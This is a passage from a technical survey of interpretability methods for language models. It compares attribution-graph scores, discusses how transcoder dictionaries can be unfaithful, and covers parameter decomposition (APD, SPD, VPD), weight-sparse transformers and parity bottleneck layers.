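Two scores measure how much of a graph comes from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes directly from nodes other than error nodes.

Two papers that build on the 2025 method report both scores. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes a software library for training cross-layer transcoders and tests it on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a cross-layer transcoder whose layers share one budget of active features instead of each having its own. Its scores are averages over 100 prompts, while the 2025 figures in the table come from one example prompt.

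| Source and dictionary | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, separate transcoders | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Ameisen and colleagues, cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK*, cross-layer with a budget for each layer | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK*, cross-layer with a shared budget | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| *CLT-Forge*, cross-layer | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |

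The two scores differ because losses compound along a path. If a fifth of every node's input comes from errors, 0.8² = 64% of the influence is traceable to the prompt after two steps, and 41% after four. Shorter paths probably explain much of the advantage of cross-layer transcoders in replacement score, since the completeness scores in the first two rows are almost the same.

The 2025 and 2026 figures come from different models and prompts, so they aren't evidence of steady progress. The *CLT-Forge* dictionaries have higher graph scores than the 18-layer model's, even though their reconstructions appear worse. They explained only 70% to 80% of the variance in the activations, while the 18-layer model's error was 11.5%. Even at a replacement score of 0.8, a fifth of the influence on the answer starts at error nodes.

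That missing share can contain the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude's refusal of a malware request that the user had disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

### Blurred features

Dictionaries can also divide a concept in ways that the model does not. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and features became more specific as the dictionary grew, a pattern called feature splitting. Graphs for two of these prompts may therefore have different nodes even if the model did the same thing both times.

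Feature absorption is a related problem, in which a general feature fails to activate where a more specific one is active. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for American cities and another for New York. Both could be active when the text mentions New York, but if the direction of the New York feature already includes "American city", that feature alone gives the same reconstruction with a smaller sparsity penalty. Training then favours a general feature that activates for every American city except New York. The graph for a prompt about New York would lack the general feature even if the model relies on the general concept for every American city, including New York.

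The evidence is mixed on how common these problems are. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) report in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that neither appeared by default in their transcoders, though some changes to training could produce both. They studied separate transcoders for each layer of smaller models, so their result doesn't contradict the "during" test.

Ameisen and colleagues deal with splitting by grouping related features by hand into "supernodes". In the acronym prompt, for example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter, D, matters for the acronym. Grouping the features makes the graph readable, but its node boundaries then depend on the analyst's judgement.

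Other features are active too often to be informative. If 88 of 10 million features are active on a typical token, the average feature is active on about one token in 110,000. A feature active on every fifth token would appear in nearly every graph, so its presence would reveal little about the prompt. Analysts often leave out such background features, including those for "this is a math problem", even when the model depends on them. Frequent features can also be important. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the features most like the model's neurons were active more than ten times as often as the rest.

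Inactive features can matter as well. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name. To explain why it answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that these features are off, but the graph shows only active features. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This comparison works only if the researcher already suspects what the model is suppressing.

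Holding attention fixed also hides why a head attends to a particular token. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not that a head attended to that token because it followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues found that this omission made their graphs essentially useless for many prompts. Kamath and colleagues later added attention scores to the graphs.

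### The right output by another route

A dictionary that left no error could still compute the answer differently from the model. Olah (2025) demonstrated this in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* with transcoders trained to imitate a network whose workings were known. The network calculates the absolute value of each number in a list x. Each number is usually zero, and otherwise random between −1 and 1. A faithful transcoder needs two features per number, one for positive values and one for negative, and on this data the transcoder learned almost exactly those features.

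Olah then made one example, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in about 5% of the training data. The network does nothing special with this example, but the transcoder developed a feature for it:

contribution to the output = p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The ordinary features for the first three numbers shifted so that they were inactive on p. Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. On the repeated example, p·x is 3 and the ReLU gives 1, so the first three outputs are all correctly 1, with one active feature instead of three.

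The transcoder's outputs differ from the network's when the input changes slightly. If the first number falls to 0.9, the network's first three outputs should be 0.9, 1 and 1. But p·x falls to 2.9 and the ReLU gives 0.9, so the transcoder outputs 0.9 for all three. A graph based on this transcoder would connect the first input to the second and third outputs, although the network processes all three separately.

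A repeated example and pressure to keep few features active produced the extra feature. Olah largely removed it by also training the transcoder to match the network's Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. He calls the results very preliminary and doubts that transcoders should perfectly match a real model's Jacobian. If features share neurons, part of the Jacobian reflects interference between them.

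The penalty on features also pushes cross-layer transcoders towards shortcuts. It depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes to different layers. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, while four separate features that each write one such vector have a total length of 4. The penalty is therefore lower when one early feature supplies several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a model of logical functions, that these transcoders can turn a circuit with several steps into a sum of one-step circuits. For example, a model might first compute whether a and b differ and whether c and d differ, and then check that both are true. A cross-layer transcoder could instead detect the four input combinations that meet both conditions and write the final answer directly,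 so the graph would give the right answer but omit the intermediate step.

In the Copenhagen example, the graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph omits this interaction. The model may really work this way, and Ameisen and colleagues accept that the cross-layer graph is unfaithful if so.

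Shabalin and Piotrowski tested transcoders for real language models. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with that of the MLP block it replaced. Nearly all of this agreement came from "neuron features", whose input and output directions closely match those of a single neuron. The other features alone reached only about 0.05. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained a dictionary of a million features twice, with different random seeds. Only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other run, and about half of those were neuron features.

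The remaining features still carry information. Some responded to particular two-word phrases, which single neurons almost never did. But a feature can be easy to describe without being something the model computes. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders score nearly as well on several evaluations when their directions barely move from their random starting values as when they are fully trained.

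Shabalin and Piotrowski also kept only the most active neurons and passed their output through one trained linear map. The resulting model predicted the original's outputs more closely than a model with transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLP output less accurately. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did worse than transcoders on every measure, but they did not use such a map. It is therefore unclear how much a dictionary improves on the neurons it replaces, at least within a single layer. A similarity of 0.3 does not mean that 70% of the mechanism is wrong, because Jacobians measure only responses to small changes and some mismatch is expected if neurons are in superposition.

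### One prompt or the whole model

For many purposes, a graph for one prompt may be enough. A researcher who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer needs only the connections it used to produce that answer. The graph leaves out the large weights from inactive features, so averages such as ERA and TWERA aren't needed. The researcher can also use the graph to choose specific interventions, and a good intervention can reveal a mistake in the graph. Error nodes mark where the explanation stops.

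Other researchers can now check such explanations on public models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for open-weight models, and Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. Some findings also hold under a different method. Earlier work had found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track a character's position within a line. Shabalin and Piotrowski found eight clear features of this kind in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, seven of which closely followed the activity of a single neuron.

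*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the more ambitious hope of reading a network like a computer program, with a description that holds in every context. Collecting more graphs would not produce such a description. Attention and normalisation change between prompts, so the same two features can have a different edge on each one. Feature splitting can give one mechanism different nodes on different prompts, and each error node is a new vector with no rule to predict the next one. Averaging the edges gives scores like ERA, which depend on the chosen text. Ameisen and colleagues describe globally valid circuits as the goal and say their graphs fall short of it.

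A graph for a single prompt can show which features led the model to refuse one request for malware, but not that the same features will make it refuse every similar request, because nobody can list every way of asking. Two-digit addition comes closest to an exception, because Ameisen and colleagues could run every problem. They found that the virtual weights between the features involved largely matched what they had seen in the graph for 36+59.

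## Splitting weights and training sparse ones

An attribution graph changes from prompt to prompt, but the model's weights stay the same. Some researchers therefore divide the weights into pieces, hoping that each piece does one job wherever the model uses it. Others train models with few nonzero weights, which makes their circuits easier to trace.

### Weights as a sum of pieces

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which treats all the weights of a network as one long vector and splits it into a sum of vectors. These pieces have to be faithful, meaning here that they add up to the original weights. This is stricter than the faithfulness of a circuit, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. The pieces also have to be minimal, so that a few of them reproduce the network's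 output on any one input. Each piece has to be simple, meaning that it involves few layers and its matrices have low rank, so they read and write along few directions.

The pentagon network, which stores five features in two dimensions, illustrates a good decomposition. Each column of its matrix W is the arrow of one feature, so W is the sum of five pieces that each keep one column and set the others to zero. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the network with a bias of −0.309 outputs 0.691 for that feature and zero for the rest. Piece 1 alone gives the same output, because the other pieces only add false readings that the bias and the ReLU remove.

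If features 1 and 3 are active together, the network wrongly outputs feature 2 at a strength of 0.309. Reproducing this error requires piece 2 as well as pieces 1 and 3, even though feature 2 is absent. A faithful decomposition therefore describes a network's interference along with its intended computation.

APD searches for such pieces with three losses. The first penalises the difference between the sum of the pieces and the original weights. The second encourages minimality. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each piece contributes to the output, keeps the k pieces with the highest estimates, and penalises any difference between their output and the original network's. The third encourages simplicity by penalising the sum of |λ|ᵖ, with p below 1, over the singular values λ of the active pieces. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its directions, so this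 penalty is lower for pieces that act mainly along a few directions.

APD found one piece per feature in toy models of superposition. It also found one piece per function in the "compressed computation" network and in a deeper version whose functions spanned several layers. The original network's apparent superposition later turned out to have another cause.

### Learning which pieces matter

APD is impractical for larger networks, as Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, explain. Each piece takes up as much memory as the whole network, the user has to guess k in advance, and gradients can misjudge a piece's importance. Their replacement, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces:

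W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ, summed over the pieces c

Piece c reads along v_c and writes along u_c. The pieces can outnumber the matrix's rows or columns, which in principle lets SPD separate circuits in superposition.

Small additional networks learn to predict the importance g of each piece on each input, from 0 to 1. During training, SPD multiplies the piece by a random mask

m = g + (1 − g) × r, with r drawn evenly between 0 and 1

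A piece with importance g = 1 stays fully on, while one with g = 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. The network with these masked weights has to give the same output as the original, while a penalty on g pushes as many pieces as possible towards zero importance. Another loss keeps the sum of the pieces close to the original weights.

Random masks are a stricter test than switching off all the pieces that seem unimportant together, which is simpler but can miss pieces that matter. Suppose one piece adds 1 to a logit and another subtracts 1. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both look unimportant, but removing either one alone changes it. Random masks would reveal that both matter because they sometimes remove one without the other.

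*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives a more extreme example. An analyst could make a separate piece for each training example that gives the right output on that example alone, then add one last piece so that they all sum to the original weights. With only the relevant piece switched on, this lookup table would reproduce every output without revealing anything about the network. It would fail under random masks because the other pieces would change the output.

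SPD recovered the known mechanisms in APD's three test networks and in two harder ones that APD could hardly decompose. But each piece belongs to a single matrix, so someone has to group the pieces that form one mechanism, and in the toy networks the right groups were already known.

### From toy networks to a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, mostly by researchers at the company Goodfire, extends SPD to a whole language model. Random masks rarely produce the most damaging combination of pieces. When the Goodfire team trained decompositions with random masks only, a deliberate search found combinations that made the output worse than guessing. The paper's method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), runs such a search during training and penalises the damage it finds.

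An unrestricted search would be too strict for circuits in superposition. Suppose 500 inactive circuits each add an error of 0.01 to a reading, with random signs. The errors largely cancel, leaving a total of about 0.22. If the search switches off every negative contribution, the total rises to about 2.5, which could easily change the answer. VPD therefore makes the search reuse its masks on many inputs, so that it is more likely to find systematic flaws than chance noise.

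VPD also adds a penalty that is higher for one piece that matters on half of all tokens than for two pieces that each matter on a quarter. The penalty addresses a limitation of rank as a measure of simplicity. In one theoretical construction, 64 circuits run in layers of 21 neurons, with only one circuit running at a time, and the weights of eight circuits can add up to a single rank-one matrix. Without the penalty, nothing would encourage VPD to separate those eight.

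The team decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, excluding the embedding. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different pieces switched on. The last column gives the fraction of its original training the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Weights used | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces fully on | 2.72 | 82% |
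| Important pieces on, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

Of the roughly 10,000 pieces that the decomposition uses, an average of 205 have nonzero importance at a token position. All the pieces together account for nearly all of the model, but using only the small set rated important for each input loses a good deal of performance.

The figure of 10,000 is also evidence about how crowded the weights are. The model has 12,288 MLP neurons, and its 24 decomposed matrices have a combined rank of up to 18,432. VPD could have used 38,912 pieces but used far fewer than the combined rank. This resembles Bushnaq's early observation that models like GPT-2 small rarely have more pieces than neurons. VPD may also have missed or merged rare circuits, so the same caution applies here.

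VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces, by a slightly different count, in runs with anywhere from half to four times the original number available, while transcoders trained on the same model used nearly every feature they were given. VPD had a lower loss than the transcoders for the same number of active units, but this advantage disappeared when the team trained the methods on the same objective.

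### Six pieces or a hundred and fifty

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The Goodfire team searched for the pieces of the model that produce this prediction and found a graph of six. Three or four of them carry the information that a princess is female from the token "princess" to the token "lost", and the others predict a pronoun after the verb. With only these six pieces active, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895. They also give the right answer for "The lady lost".

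But when a search chooses the strengths of the remaining pieces to do the most damage, the probability falls below 0.0005. The six pieces promote "her" enough when the computations that would predict something else are off, but they can't suppress those computations. Including the adversarial search in the pruning produced a 150-piece graph that kept the probability at 0.443 under attack.

The small graph is easier to read and would pass an ordinary test of circuit faithfulness, yet it omits most of what the prediction depends on. The team suspects that much of the literature on finding circuits with masks has the same problem. This could also help explain Chen and colleagues' nearly separate sheaves, which work with every other edge switched off.

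An adversarial search may exaggerate the problem because, on a single prompt, it can tune its masks to that prompt's noise. Some of the 150 pieces may therefore be there only to control interference. Another example doesn't depend on an adversarial search. On a prompt with an unclosed angle bracket, removing a few pieces from layer 1's attention output in the full model lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing the same pieces from the isolated circuit left the probability at about 1, so testing the circuit by itself would have made them look irrelevant.

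Adversarial robustness would also let researchers combine explanations, which they can't do with ordinary attribution graphs. If the unimportant pieces can have any strength without changing the answer, the pieces needed for one prompt can stay on during another. The graphs for "The princess lost" and "The prince lost" have 150 and 160 pieces, and 95 pieces appear at the same positions in both, an intersection over union of 0.44. The shared pieces include the path that starts from the verb, while the path for "female" appears only in the princess graph.

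VPD is not yet robust enough to guarantee such combinations. A 20-step search changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83, while a 320-step search changed them by 40. The team doesn't know how much robustness is necessary, since complete robustness would rule out valid descriptions of circuits in superposition. VPD's graphs also show how strongly pieces influence each other on a prompt, but not how they combine inside neurons.

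The method does describe attention in more useful units than whole heads. An attention score is a sum of contributions from pairs of query and key pieces, and in layer 1 a single pair makes several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing that pair's contribution greatly reduces this attention in all of those heads. An analyst who studied one head at a time would split this mechanism into several circuits.

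Editing a piece can also change a behaviour, but with side effects. The team chose a piece that responds to the first character of emoticons and changed its output so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning with 947 examples achieved this with fewer side effects than the edit. Compared with the edit, fine-tuning with only ten examples caused fewer side effects near the emoticons but more in other text. The team acknowledges that it picked a favourable case.

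### When one weight serves two features

All these methods assume that a network's weights are the sum of the weights of its mechanisms. Olah and colleagues doubt this. Suppose two features share one dimension in opposite directions, so the network stores h = f₁ − f₂, and the next layer has to double both. A single weight of 2 does this. If each feature had its own mechanism with a weight of 2, the sum would be 4. Here the shared weight is the maximum of the weights the features need, rather than their sum.

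A decomposition would probably produce one piece that matters whenever either feature is present. That may be a fair description, since the network performs the same operation on both. But editing the weight to change one feature will also change the other, and the frequency penalty can't separate them as long as the pieces must add up to 2.

Features can also partly share weights. Suppose three features are unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and the network has to double all three. A matrix that doubles every vector in the plane does this. If each feature instead gets its own piece, which reads the component along that feature's direction and writes twice as much along it, the three pieces add up to a matrix that triples every vector. Scaling each piece to two thirds of its strength corrects the sum, but then a feature's own piece multiplies it by only 4/3, and the other two pieces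 have to supply the missing 2/3. All three pieces are then necessary whenever any feature is active, so the decomposition is no longer minimal.

The Goodfire model shows signs of such sharing. Some VPD pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the incoming signal was positive or negative, which would be expected if opposed features shared a weight. Labelling the positive and negative activations separately would make these pieces easier to interpret, but the weights would still be shared. It is unclear how often this happens, and successful tests on toy models provide little evidence about it if the mechanisms in those models happen to be additive.

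### Training with most weights at zero

Researchers can instead try to remove the connections that circuits don't need. Removing them after training left millions of helpful connections in the tiny model from *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Olah and colleagues suggest learning which virtual weights to remove by putting a small penalty on those that remain, similar to Drori's 2025 work.

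In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made the weights sparse during training. After each update, they kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the others to zero. The matrices started dense and gradually became sparser, until about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many computations, and the limit on nonzero weights discourages spreading a concept over more neurons than necessary.

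The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple two-choice tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they learned which nodes to keep and fixed the rest at their average activation over the training data. Each node was a single neuron, a single channel within an attention head, or an individual read from or write to the residual stream. They counted each nonzero weight between two remaining nodes as an edge.

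The resulting circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models with the same loss on ordinary code. Some of this difference may come from how edges were counted, because the method prunes nodes rather than edges, so a dense circuit keeps every connection between its remaining nodes, including useless ones. Removing a circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

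### Two circuits in sparse models

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron's output is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key, so the end of the string attends to the opening mark. The head then copies the second neuron's output, which selects the matching closing mark.

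Even this circuit isn't completely separate from the rest of the model. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections in total, and the circuit uses nine of them. Some of its nodes also respond to unrelated things in ordinary code.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If each open bracket counts as 1, two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 50 tokens they give only 0.04. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, even with no parts removed. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused it to close an un-nested list with two brackets.

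These predictions are better evidence than the circuit's score on its own task, because they concern the full model on new kinds of input. The other circuits need similar checks. Gao and colleagues trained their masks without an adversarial search, as the Goodfire team did when it found the six-piece graph, and they acknowledge that average ablation measures faithfulness imperfectly. A sparse model has fewer connections through which excluded parts could interfere, but a small circuit in it could still omit something important.

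On harder tasks, the circuits were less tidy. The main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and related parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their simplified explanation have another 1,217. Concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though less so than in dense models.

### The cost of sparsity and bridges to dense models

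Making a model sparser while keeping its total size fixed makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Increasing the total number of parameters while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Current hardware handles scattered nonzero weights inefficiently, and Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. They also found it hard to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

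To explain an existing dense model, researchers trained a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before every attention layer and MLP block. Training also includes hybrids that use some layers from each model and must reproduce the dense model's predictions. A researcher can then find a circuit in the sparse model, change one of its nodes, and translate the change into the dense model.

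Gao and colleagues tested this on two four-layer sparse models linked to the same dense one. They prompted the models with a string that began with a double quotation mark and changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark. The dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. In another test, they changed the signal for the start of a line. This made the dense model more likely to end "return True" with a colon, as if the line had begun with "while", but the effect was smaller.

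These results show that the two models represent some of the same information, but not that they compute it in the same way, since the bridges are also trained to translate between them. A sparse model could produce similar activations through different computations, as a transcoder can. A stronger test would be to ablate the parts of the dense model that correspond to each step of the sparse circuit.

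### A sparse bottleneck before each MLP

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, left the weights dense but restricted the input to the MLP blocks. Before each MLP block, their model converts the residual stream into a small number of active features from a much larger dictionary, then rebuilds the block's input from those features alone. The MLP therefore receives only what the features represent, whereas an autoencoder trained afterwards may find features that the model never uses.

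Large dictionaries usually take too much memory to include in every layer. Mack and colleagues avoid storing theirs by calculating most feature directions from the feature's number. For each coordinate, a fixed rule selects some of the number's binary digits and counts how many are 1. An even count makes the coordinate positive and an odd count makes it negative. The number 6 is 110 in binary, so a coordinate that uses the first two digits is positive, and one that uses the first and third is negative. The digits are chosen so that any two directions in a stream of d dimensions have a dot product no larger than

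2/√d + 1/d

in size, which is about 0.06 for 1,024 dimensions. The model searches the dictionary in stages, scoring only the features connected to those it has already selected.

The largest model has 1.3 billion parameters, and Mack and colleagues estimate that training at this scale costs 8 to 14 times as much as training a dense model of similar ability. In three known circuits, including the one for IOI, they could change the model's answer by editing fewer features than with sparse autoencoders. The improvement was smallest for IOI, which depends mainly on attention. The bottleneck features also showed almost no feature absorption, but were harder for an automated judge to interpret.

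Most features had unrelated meanings at positive and negative activations, so Mack and colleagues counted each sign as a separate feature. Two concepts can therefore share a direction even in a model designed to be interpretable. The attention layers have no bottleneck, because adding one made the results less interpretable. The MLP weights remain dense, so a clear list of a block's inputs still doesn't show how the block combines them.

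### Explaining a model or replacing it

The methods differ most in whether they explain a model that already exists.

| Method | What it explains | What happens to interference | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | the original weights | it stays in the weights, mostly in pieces marked unimportant | 67 million parameters |
| Weight-sparse training | the newly trained model | fewer connections reduce it | tens of millions of nonzero weights |
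| Weight-sparse model with bridges | possibly a linked dense model | it may remain in the dense model | four-layer models |
| Parity bottlenecks | the inputs to the new model's MLP blocks | nearly perpendicular features limit it there | 1.3 billion parameters |

VPD has the strongest claim to explain the original model, because its pieces add up to the model's own weights. For the same reason, it can't make the circuits more separate than they are. VPD marks a piece as unimportant based on its effect on the output, but the piece can still disturb another circuit when someone edits or attacks the model.

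Sparse training can remove interference because it changes the network being explained. It is useful for studying what clean circuits look like, and perhaps for building small models that people can check. It helps much less with a large model already in use, unless the bridges prove reliable. Beyond the bridges, the only evidence Gao and colleagues offer that sparse and dense models work similarly is that they tend to predict the same tokens poorly, which could also happen if their mechanisms were quite different.

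None of these methods has been used at the scale of current frontier models. Shi and colleagues regard the scalability and mechanistic interpretation of parameter decomposition as unsettled. To reduce the computation required, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on text about a narrow subject, such as deception or refusal, and the Goodfire team suggests decomposing a model only for the data of interest. Either approach could make large models practical to study. But the researcher would have to choose the data in advance, and the explanation would omit any circuit that becomes active only in situations the data doesn't cover.
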